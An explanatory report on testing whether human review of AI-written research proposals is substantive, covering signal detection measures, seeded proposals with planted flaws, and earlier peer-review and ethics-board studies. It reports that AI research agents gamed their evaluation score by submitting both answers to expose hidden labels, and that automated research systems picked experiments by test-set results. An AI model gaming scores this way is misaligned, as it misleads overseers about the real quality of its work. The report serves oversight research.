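# Measuring whether human review of AI research proposals is substantive

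## What people approve when AI proposes research, and what counts as substantive review

A research proposal is a plan submitted for approval that sets out a question, a method, the expected results and the resources needed. Funding agencies, ethics boards and heads of laboratories have long decided which proposals go ahead. In the last few years, AI systems have begun to write proposals too, far faster than people can, but a person usually still approves them. That person may have examined the plan closely or just clicked a button, and the record of the decision looks the same either way. Few researchers have measured the review of AI proposals directly. Most evidence about reviewers comes from journals, grant panels, ethics boards and courts, and it applies only partly to AI proposals.

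### From a single experiment to a year's agenda

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, because a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time or resources. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each roughly 280 words long and covering the problem, the research questions, the deliverable and a step-by-step approach. The human proposals they used as seeds were longer, about 700 words. Each planned four months of work for one or two researchers, with $15,000 a month for computing, so approving such a proposal commits these resources on the basis of a page or two of text.

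People also approve things much smaller and much larger than this. At the small end, they review a single experiment. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), expects scientists to start the working day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a database. The reviewer would approve the experiment after it had run, and so would control only what happens next. At the large end, Google DeepMind raises the possibility that agents will propose the top hypotheses for an entire field, along with very expensive plans for testing them, and leaves open how a national funder should handle such proposals.

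A person may approve single experiments, a year's agenda, or something in between, such as a research direction that leaves the ideas to the AI. Larger units mean fewer decisions, each with greater consequences. Reviewing every experiment gives a person too many proposals to read. A year's agenda is only one document, but the flaw that matters may be in a later experiment that nobody has written down yet.

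### How much AI proposes in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Anyone who wanted to follow all of that work would have about 25 hours of it to look through each working day.

Very little of the agents' output consisted of proposals, though. OpenAI sorted it using a taxonomy of AI research from the institute Epoch AI, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Code was the largest category in January and grew further by August, while high-level planning remained a very small share. The company says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. People also had to steer the agents, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour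 range over six months.

The small share of agents' output that is planning is weak evidence that agents have little influence over plans. A plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so one page from an agent could direct weeks of work and add little to a count of output. The share may also grow. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

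In the laboratory sciences, Google DeepMind argues, agents have made hypotheses plentiful and easy to produce, while refuting them remains slow and costly because cells take time to grow and someone has to make a catalyst before measuring it. Some of the hypotheses are very good. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not published the answer. When he described the problem to Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist, it returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one matched the team's own. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs to try against liver fibrosis, and Co-Scientist picked three. In human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs showed a benefit and neither of Peltz's did. Google DeepMind chose to publicize these cases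 about its own product, so they don't show how often Co-Scientist is wrong, but they do show that refusing every proposal would mean losing some good ones.

Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent verifying AI output. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) gives the figures. Of 637 scientists, 41 percent said their backlog had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Among those who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented.

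Anthropic has gone furthest in letting agents choose the ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score ran from 0 (no better than the weaker model) to 1 (as good as training on correct labels). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. People set the problem, the score and a starting point for each agent, but nobody approved the individual ideas. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes the starting points as intentionally ambiguous: one agent should try interpretability tools, another should think about reweighting the data.

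That left the people responsible for a score, and the agents found ways to game it. One way was to submit both possible answers to a test question and see which raised the score, which revealed the hidden label. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Encouragingly for reviewers, they also found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with the solutions themselves would have. They expect this to change if agents go on optimising for results alone.

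In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* extended the method to ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy. The agent made more than 150 attempts in a single run on deception. Before each method ran, another AI agent read it to enforce the rules of the experiment. People still chose the problems, benchmarks and rules, but an AI now approved the individual ideas.

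### The counterfactual test

Review is substantive when its outcome depends on what the proposal contains, so that the reviewer would probably have rejected a seriously flawed version or sent it back for changes to its substance. In nominal review, the reviewer approves the proposal whatever it contains.

Under this definition, whether a review is substantive depends on how the reviewer would have responded to a flawed version of the proposal. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan for a drug trial. If they would also have approved the same plan without a control group, under the same conditions, then their approval gives no information about the plan's quality, even if the plan was excellent. The proposal's later success or failure therefore doesn't determine whether the review was substantive.

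The comparison should change only the proposal and keep everything else fixed, including any software that screens proposals before they reach the reviewer. If the software would have caught the missing control group, the process as a whole is sound, but the reviewer may still be adding nothing. The comparison includes the word "probably" because even a careful reviewer misses things, so the test is about a tendency over many decisions, which a single approval can't reveal. The answer can also differ by type of flaw. For example, a statistician may catch nearly every bad sample size but miss every invented citation.

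"Seriously" needs a threshold, or any quibble would count. The instructions Baig and colleagues gave their reviewers are a usable model. Under them, a proposal that should have used another dataset has a minor fault, which the team can fix along the way. One that repeats a well-known published paper without adding anything deserves a penalty, and one that would need a drastic change of course to become a good project fails. On this model, a flaw is serious if the approving body would have stopped the proposal had it known about the flaw.

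An approving body relies on review to keep bad research from going ahead. A reviewer who spends two days on a proposal but lacks the training to spot its flaw serves that purpose no better than one who just clicks a button to approve it. This standard may seem hard on conscientious people, and the reviewer's effort does matter for how one treats them, but it doesn't make the review any more likely to stop bad research.

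UK data-protection law draws a similar distinction, treating a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. According to *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate does not qualify. In one of the ICO's case studies, software scores job applicants by marking them red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but in practice looks properly at the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

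So the same person can review some cases substantively and others only nominally in a single afternoon, and a machine's ranking can determine which cases get substantive review. In hiring, rejections are rubber-stamped, whereas with research proposals the worry is mainly about approvals. The same pattern could easily occur with research proposals, since an agent like Co-Scientist also delivers its ideas in ranked order. However, the ICO's evidence covers how employers organise the work and doesn't include how many decisions were wrong.

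The ICO also says that helping to design and configure a scoring system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions, because the design comes long before any particular case and can't alter it. By the same reasoning, the choice of a problem and a score for a team of agents in Anthropic's experiments is worth reviewing, but making that choice doesn't count as reviewing the ideas the agents go on to try.

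### Attention, competence and the power to refuse

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, separates monitoring (what the overseer can know) from intervention (what the overseer can do). Monitoring needs both attention and competence. A review may therefore be nominal because the reviewer is inattentive, lacks competence, or cannot intervene.

Attention is the most obvious requirement of substantive review. When Baig and colleagues recorded pairs of researchers arguing over proposals they had scored differently, 17 percent of the 129 disagreements arose because one of them had misread the text. The researchers were experienced and paid for the work, and each proposal was under 300 words. They had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals, or six minutes each.

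A reviewer needs competence to recognise a flaw that is in plain view. In another 9 percent of the disagreements, one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead Co-Scientist, points out that one made-up claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and that catching it can take a scientist with deep expertise. But expertise doesn't help if the proposal leaves out information the expert needs. In interviews with 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), the AI research institute Ai2 found that checking the final answer was only part of the difficulty. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent omitted, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it accessed.

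Power is the opportunity and the means to stop or change the thing under review. A junior scientist has no power if a director always overturns their refusals, nor does someone who reads the plan after the run has finished. This is easy to overlook because a reviewer without power may still write thorough and correct comments.

To stop a flawed proposal a reviewer needs all three, one after another, so the chances multiply:

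P(stop, given a flaw) = P(reads the part with the flaw) × P(recognises it, having read it) × P(refuses and the refusal holds, having recognised it)

Suppose a reviewer reads the relevant passage in 90 percent of flawed proposals, recognises the flaw in 80 percent of those, and always has a refusal upheld. Review then stops 72 percent of flawed proposals (0.9 × 0.8 × 1). If the director overturns half of the refusals, that falls to 36 percent, and more careful reading could raise it to 40 percent at most. An organisation that responds to every failure of review by telling people to read more slowly may therefore be working on the wrong factor.

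### Four outcomes and three reviewers

Each proposal is either seriously flawed or sound, and the reviewer either stops it or approves it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Seriously flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped** | hit | false alarm |
| **Approved** | miss | correct approval |

The hit rate is the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer stops (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer stops (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct approvals). The base rate is the share of all submitted proposals that are seriously flawed, whether or not the reviewer stops them.

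The table comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Describing a reviewer requires both rates, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100 percent by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI models that oversee other models' recommendations, and distinguishes the overseer's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound, and it grows with the gap between hits and false alarms. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting. A reviewer who becomes stricter requires less evidence, which raises both hits and false alarms without improving sensitivity. Under the counterfactual test, sensitivity is what makes a review substantive.

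In a hypothetical example, a research organisation receives 2,000 AI-written proposals in a year, of which 100 are seriously flawed, a base rate of 5 percent. Three reviewers each decide on all 2,000. Reviewer A reads them and stops 70 flawed ones and 95 sound ones. Reviewer B stops the same number, 165, but picks them at random, so about 8 are flawed. Reviewer C approves everything.

| Reviewer | Flawed, stopped | Flawed, approved | Sound, stopped | Sound, approved | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
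|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 95 | 1,805 | 70% | 5% |
| B | about 8 | about 92 | about 157 | about 1,743 | about 8% | about 8% |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 | 0% | 0% |

A's review is substantive, though far from perfect. B's and C's are nominal. B's looks busier than C's, but a proposal has about a 92 percent chance of B's approval whatever it contains.

When flaws are rare, a reviewer who never opens a file can get a larger share of decisions right than a good reviewer. C is right about all 1,900 sound proposals and so scores 95 percent, while A is right about 1,875 of the 2,000 and scores just under 94. The two columns of the table therefore have to stay separate.

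This arithmetic depends on the example's assumption that 100 proposals are flawed. A real organisation can see how many proposals each reviewer stopped and how many went ahead, but not which were flawed. Asking a second expert gives only an unreliable answer. When Baig and colleagues compared the preferences of researchers who had scored the proposals alone, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Misreading and ignorance explain only part of the disagreement. In 44 percent of the recorded disagreements, the two researchers had different expectations about what would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and closer reading would not settle either.

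Waiting for results is a limited way to check a reviewer's decisions, because results arrive slowly and a sound plan can produce a disappointing one. Wen and colleagues found that many ideas that seemed principled in the abstract did not work, while their agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure. Proposals that a reviewer stops never produce results, so waiting can't show which ones were stopped by mistake.

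In a small blind trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two machine-written proposals in a real selection meeting for the Anthropic Fellows Program, and nobody noticed. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. The researchers attribute this partly to the limits of review under time pressure, with up to 30 minutes per proposal, and partly to the models' ability to write good proposals. The trial can't show how much each contributed, because no one had established beforehand whether the proposals were good.

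Calculating the true hit rate on real proposals would require a count of the flawed ones, and nobody knows which those are. An organisation can instead estimate the hit rate by planting seeded proposals, whose flaws it wrote itself, or by paying for deep audits, which re-examine a sample of past decisions slowly and independently.

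## Seeded proposals with known flaws: how the test is built and scored

Reviewers receive seeded proposals mixed in with real ones, without knowing which are which, and the share of seeds they stop estimates their hit rate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in similar tests, people reviewing manuscripts found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Most recent work tests AI reviewers instead, but many of its lessons about making a good seed apply to human reviewers too.

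### Making and placing a seed

A seed starts as a sound proposal. If the original already has a serious flaw, a reviewer may stop it for that reason and get credit for a planted flaw they never saw. To reduce this risk, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors only in papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. It also used recent papers, because an AI model that had seen the original in training might spot the change from memory. People remember papers too. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) got permission from the journal and the authors, then gave trainee neurologists articles that were several years old, which the trainees were unlikely to have read. For AI proposals, an organisation could start from plans that have passed a deep audit, as long as the current reviewers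 haven't seen them.

The next step is to add a flaw, and one is enough. Wong and colleagues put ten errors in each manuscript, which suited teaching statistics. In a test of approval, ten flaws would give a reviewer ten chances to reject the proposal, and the decision wouldn't show which flaws they had missed. Hiding a single flaw properly may still take several edits. If the methods section of a drug trial no longer mentions a control group but the budget still pays for 60 control patients, a reviewer could notice the mismatch without knowing why the trial needs a control group.

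The wording can also give a seed away. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, planted flaws in an invented study of environmental policy to test software that audits such studies. Their first method added a sentence that named the flaw, and a detector that searched for phrases of that kind caught every one. They then deleted the supporting evidence instead, or rewrote a passage to describe a bad design in ordinary prose. With these changes, the keyword detector caught 2 of 11 flaws, while AI pipelines that judged the evidence caught 8 to 11. A person who skims for warning signs could likewise do well on the first kind of seed and badly on the second.

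Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and also made the first set too easy. Making the errors harder to find required deleting key passages as well as inserting mistakes. The seven errors in the final set that no AI system caught were all deletions. But deletions are difficult to use in short proposals, such as the 280-word ones Baig and colleagues tested. A plan of that length leaves out most details, so if it doesn't mention a control group, a reviewer may reasonably assume the team will include one. The proposal therefore has to state the flaw explicitly, for example by saying that every patient will receive the drug.

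Independent experts then see the flaw marked and decide whether it is serious enough that the approving body would stop the proposal. When people checked 118 of the errors in *FLAWS*, they judged 110 to be valid. The other eight only restated assumptions or limitations of the original paper, so a reviewer would not be wrong to let them through. Experts seem to agree much more on planted flaws than on general quality. Two annotators agreed on whether each of the 58 errors they both examined was valid, whereas the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on which proposals were better about as often as they would by chance.

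Other experts check that a reviewer could find the flaw. They get the unmarked proposal, plenty of time and the knowledge that something is wrong with it. If none of them finds the flaw, it would be unfair to fault a reviewer who misses it in twenty minutes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the researchers first confirmed that reviewers could detect the planted contradictions. Xi and colleagues wanted a difficult benchmark, so they instead threw out the errors that an AI model found. A hit rate on seeds selected that way would underestimate the share of flaws that reviewers catch in general.

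Whether reviewers can find a flaw also depends on what they receive. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an AI auditor look for methodological flaws in research done by other AI systems. It was right 51 percent of the time with only the final paper, and 74 percent with the logs and code as well. A seeded proposal whose flaw is visible only in the code is a fair test of reviewers who normally get the code. Reviewers who don't get the code will miss the flaw however carefully they read, and the organisation needs to change what it gives them.

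The test needs clean controls as well as seeds, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seed. The closest control is the same proposal without the flaw. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, gave AI reviewers one clean copy and three altered copies of each of 30 papers. An AI reviewer can read each copy afresh, but a person would recognise the second one, so the organisation can randomly assign the seeded version to some human reviewers and the clean version to others. Each reviewer still gets both seeds and controls, but never two versions of the same proposal. The real proposals in the queue can't serve as controls, because nobody knows which are sound.

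Seeds and controls go into the normal queue and must look like the rest of it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of AI-written proposals and 72 percent of human-written ones, so a human-written seed might stand out among AI proposals. Having the AI system that writes the real proposals also write the seed is safer, and the seed's length, format and named sender should match too. If software screens the proposals first, it should also screen the seeds. A seed that the software catches gives no information about the reviewer, and one added after screening may contain a flaw that the reviewer would never see in practice.

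The reviewer then decides as usual, and the organisation saves the decision and the written reasons before it reveals which proposals were seeds. It has to withdraw any approved seed before anyone spends money or computing time on it. When a grant panel pays out months after approval, one person with a list can do this. An agent may start an experiment seconds after approval, so the software that launches experiments needs to block seeds using a list that reviewers can't see. The organisation should also remove the seed from the archive, or another agent may later find it and build on it.

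### Six kinds of flaw

A useful set of seeds covers several kinds of flaw, because catching them takes different skills.

| Flaw | Example of a seed | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric that does not test the hypothesis | The hypothesis is that a new model uses less energy, but the only measurement is accuracy | Comparing the hypothesis with the measurements |
| Leaked test data | The team trains 20 models, picks the one with the best test score and reports that score as its result | Following the data through every step |
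| Missing control | Every patient gets the drug, and the team will credit any recovery to it | Thinking of other explanations for the result |
| False citation | The plan depends on a published result, but the cited paper reports the opposite | Opening the cited paper |
| Impossible budget | One researcher, working 1 percent of full time, will run a two-year trial | Arithmetic and some knowledge of costs |
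| Hidden hazard | A setup script in the appendix gives an agent permission to change live patient records | Reading the appendix and understanding the permission |

The leaked-data example resembles something AI systems do. Luo and colleagues tested two systems that carry out whole research projects. Both used a score that included test results to choose which experiments to report, and both favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. Neither system trained on the test data.

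Flaws of the same type can vary in severity. Zubeldia and colleagues made subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error, including false citations. In a subtle false citation, they changed a figure quoted from another paper from 14.3 to 16.5 percent. In a clear one, they changed a claim about some of the ways dark matter might annihilate into a claim about all of them. In a blatant one, they changed the upper limit on the energy of certain cosmic rays to a lower limit. On the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 46.7 percent of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. That advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, where the models seemed able to draw on the literature without retrieving it. A human expert could also catch some false citations from memory, so catching one doesn't prove that the reviewer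 opened the source.

How severe an error is for its type can differ from how much it matters to an approval decision. Some of the subtle errors in that benchmark were typing mistakes, and no sensible funder would refuse a project over one. Such errors can show whether someone read a passage, but they shouldn't be counted in a hit rate for seriously flawed proposals.

### Two models for making flaws

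Two papers from 2026 planted flaws in proposals rather than finished research. Both tested AI reviewers, so their detection rates can't be used to estimate how well a human reviewer would do. The papers are useful mainly for their methods.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) contains 1,099 proposals built from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper and left out the results. Ho and colleagues labelled the proposals sound or unsound using ICLR reviewers' soundness scores. To plant flaws, they replaced the names of the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from a different field and left the hypotheses unchanged. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, approved 77.0 percent of the originals and 1.0 percent of the altered versions.

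GPT-5.4 did much worse on flaws nobody had planted. It approved about 35 percent of the proposals labelled unsound, and the average for the twelve models in the study was 74 percent. One such proposal was for a speech-processing system that would need less computing power, but its metrics covered only output quality. GPT-5.4 pointed this out but still rated the proposal sound. The conference reviewers had seen each study's results, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that weren't visible in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. On average, the models still approved about 65 percent of those the researchers called unsound.

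Swapping datasets and metrics is therefore an easy way to test whether a reviewer reads the plan at all. But an organisation that used only such glaring mismatches would probably overestimate how many ordinary flaws its reviewers catch.

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, and designed 42 alterations along six axes of quality: funding, timeline, competency, alignment with the funder's call, clarity and impact. One funding alteration cut staff time from 40 percent of a full-time post to 1 percent but left the costs the same. Others removed evidence of a team member's skills, compressed the schedule, replaced the intended beneficiaries with irrelevant ones, or deleted the explanations of acronyms.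 This method produces many flawed proposals from a few confidential ones, so it would suit an organisation with few sound proposals to spare.

The AI reviewers, all based on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, detected 21.2 percent of the alterations. The rate was about 41 percent for alignment and 6 percent for clarity. The alignment changes were made to the funder's call rather than the proposal, so they test something slightly different from the rest. Testing whether reviewers notice a proposal that serves the wrong aim would need another kind of seed. Many of the clarity changes wouldn't count as serious flaws, since a funder wouldn't refuse a good project over an unexplained acronym. Not all the original proposals were known to be sound, as the EPSRC had turned one down and three were still awaiting a decision. An organisation that borrows the method should add expert checks that would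 remove these problems, and should also plant hazards, which neither study did.

### Stopping a seed and naming its flaw

Naming the flaw in a seeded proposal is stronger evidence of substantive review than stopping the proposal, because it is much harder to name a specific flaw, such as a missing control group, by luck. A reviewer who stops 30 percent of sound proposals would stop about 12 out of 40 seeded ones without noticing any of the planted flaws.

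| | Named the flaw | Did not name the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped the seed** | Strong evidence of substantive review | Possibly luck, general strictness or an objection to something else |
| **Approved the seed** | The reviewer thought the flaw minor, or had no power to refuse | A plain miss |

Reviewers who name a flaw and approve the proposal anyway need a different remedy from those who miss the flaw. Approval on the binding condition that the team add a control group counts as stopping the proposal, because it sends the proposal back for a substantive change.

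Thorne and colleagues gave full marks for criticising the planted flaw or a direct consequence of it, half marks for an ambiguous comment, and nothing for criticism that could apply to any proposal or for mentioning the altered passage with approval. This rule would work for human reviewers too, but it needs a limit on the number of objections, or a reviewer could list every common fault and name the planted one by chance. In Litvak's test, one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and caught 52. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were correct. Xi and colleagues allowed ten passages per paper and limited their length, so that a model couldn't succeed by marking the entire text.

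Deciding whether a comment names the flaw takes some judgement. Xi and colleagues' annotators disagreed in 11 percent of cases about whether a model had found the planted error, so it is worth having two people score the reasons separately, without knowing who wrote them.

### The sensitivity index

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"):

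d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.645.

The formula assumes that every proposal makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that the reviewer stops it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound proposals and another for flawed ones, which arouse more suspicion on average. The curves overlap because some sound proposals look worse than some flawed ones. The distance between their centres is d′. A reviewer who can't tell flawed from sound has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means less overlap.

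Reviewer A from the earlier example stopped 70 percent of flawed proposals and 5 percent of sound ones:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.524 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.17

Reviewer B stopped about 8 percent of both flawed and sound proposals, so the two z values cancel and d′ is 0. If Reviewer A became stricter and stopped 20 percent of sound proposals, with the same d′ of 2.17, A would stop about 91 percent of flawed ones (the hit rate).

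In *SoundnessBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 with a standard prompt rejected 28.2 percent of unsound proposals and 2.8 percent of sound ones, which works out to a d′ of about 1.3. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, Claude's hit rate rose to 72.2 percent, but its false-alarm rate rose to 33.6 percent and d′ fell to about 1.0. Anyone who looked only at the hit rate would have thought the model had improved a lot. Under the same strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or unsound.

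Measured by d′, the planted mismatches were much easier to detect than the natural flaws. GPT-5.4's approval rates under the standard prompt give a d′ of about 3.1 for the swapped datasets and metrics and about 1.0 for the natural flaws.

Because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, d′ has no value for reviewer C, who approves everything. A common correction adds half a stop and half an approval to the seeds and the same to the controls. With equal numbers of seeds and controls, C's d′ is then 0, as it should be. With the example's 100 flawed and 1,900 sound proposals, it would be about 0.9, even though C stops none of them. It is safest to use equal numbers and to report both rates alongside d′. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is doubtful when a test mixes blatant seeds with subtle ones, so it helps to report results separately for each level of severity.

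### How many seeds a test needs

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. A reviewer who stops 28 of 40 seeds has a measured hit rate of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95 out of 100 repeated tests. Stopping 7 of 10 seeds also gives 70 percent, but with an interval of about 40 to 89 percent. That result is consistent both with a reviewer who misses more than half of all flaws and with one who catches nearly 90 percent of them.

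These are Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples, and which Zhang and colleagues also used. For n seeds and a measured hit rate p, the limits are:

(p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n), where k = 1.96

If reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeds, the interval is (0.748 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or about 55 to 82 percent. At the same hit rate, 100 seeds would narrow it to about 60 to 78 percent, and 320 seeds to about 65 to 75 percent. In an organisation that receives 2,000 proposals a year, 320 seeds and as many controls would add almost a third to the reviewers' work, while 40 of each would add 4 percent. Pooling several reviewers' results gives a better estimate for the team, but it can hide one person who approves everything.

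Splitting the results by type of flaw increases the uncertainty. Forty seeds spread over six types leave six or seven of each. In Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, the best system found 46.7 percent of 45 citation errors in astrophysics papers, with a margin of 13 points either way. They grouped errors from the same paper when calculating this margin, because all the errors in a paper that is hard to follow may be equally hard to find. Thorne and colleagues collected more than 7,000 AI reviews of altered proposals, but the proposals were all versions of the same six applications. Similarly, if an organisation makes 40 seeds from four originals, its true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

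The false-alarm rate needs an interval too. If reviewer A stops 2 of 40 controls, the measured rate is 5 percent, but the interval runs from about 1 to 17 percent. Combined with 28 hits on 40 seeds, this puts A's d′ between roughly 1.4 and 2.9. Most of that uncertainty comes from the controls, so an organisation that can add a few more test proposals would learn more about A's sensitivity by adding controls than by adding seeds.

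## What seeded tests have found, and how they mislead

The largest seeded tests of human reviewers were part of research on reviewer training at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They sent the papers one at a time, several months apart, to 607 reviewers who knew that the papers were part of a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported that the reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some of that rise came from dropout, because reviewers who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, while those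 who carried on had found 2.67.

Most reviewers nevertheless recommended rejection, correctly for papers this bad. Among those who continued, 70 percent had recommended rejecting the first paper. Reviewers could miss most of the errors and still reject a paper because each paper had so many. If a reviewer has an independent 29 percent chance of noticing each of nine errors, the chance of noticing at least one is about 95 percent. A proposal with a single flaw gives the reviewer only one such chance, so the share of errors noticed is a better guide than the rejection rate to how reviewers would do on such proposals. It may slightly underestimate their performance, because some reviewers probably stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper.

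One group of reviewers had a full day of training between the first and second papers, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got neither.

| | No training | Self-taught | Training day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found, third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Recommended rejection, second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

By the third paper, about six months later, the difference in errors found was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for results on the first paper. The self-taught group still rejected more often, at 91 percent versus 74 percent for the untrained group. That pattern would fit reviewers who had become stricter without becoming much better at finding flaws. The trial can't show whether this happened, because it included no clean papers as controls and so had no false-alarm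 rate.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers ten trials up to April 2022, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. In its only result on finding errors, reviewers found on average 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty. The result comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, which is almost certainly the *BMJ* trial again, since *Keep calm and carry on* gives 418 as the smallest number of reviewers for any of the three test papers. So Cochrane's figure doesn't independently confirm the *BMJ*'s.

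*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) provides some independent support. The trial planted eight weaknesses in a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. Of 420 reviewers, 221 sent in a report, and on average they commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average.

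All these reviewers were reading finished papers. A proposal is usually much shorter and has no odd results that might alert a reader to a fault in the method, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well people review proposals. Still, experienced reviewers who had volunteered for a study missed most of the individual flaws, so an organisation would need a good reason to expect much better from its own staff.

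### A fictitious device and three ethics boards

The closest precedent for seeding proposals comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. A US trial of an experimental drug or medical device on people can't begin until an institutional review board, a kind of ethics committee, has approved the plan. Some boards are private companies separate from the organisations whose research they review, and Congress had asked whether those companies reviewed plans properly. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described the GAO's investigation to a House subcommittee.

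Investigators with no expertise in the subject invented a device to help women heal after surgery. They made up its specifications using information from the internet, and the device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) examples of significant-risk devices. Their plan for testing it was deliberately vague in places. The company behind it had only a mailbox for an address, and the investigators forged a CV and a medical licence for its researcher. They sent the plan to three real review boards, chosen because they asked for less initial paperwork than others. They falsely told the first board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

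The first board asked only for minor edits, mainly to make the consent form understandable at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote the form with medical information they found online, and the board approved the plan unanimously. According to its minutes, members thought the device was "probably very safe" and took the FDA clearance as evidence that they didn't need to assess the risk further. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. The board also approved the plan without seeing the animal studies it mentioned. This was an established board that had approved trials for major drug companies.

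The second board also noticed the animal studies and asked for the results. The third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked when and where the testing would happen. The investigators lacked the expertise to answer, so they withdrew the plan from both boards. When they telephoned afterwards, an employee of the second board called the plan "junk". A member of the third said it was the riskiest thing he had seen on that board and that the members had voted unanimously to reject it.

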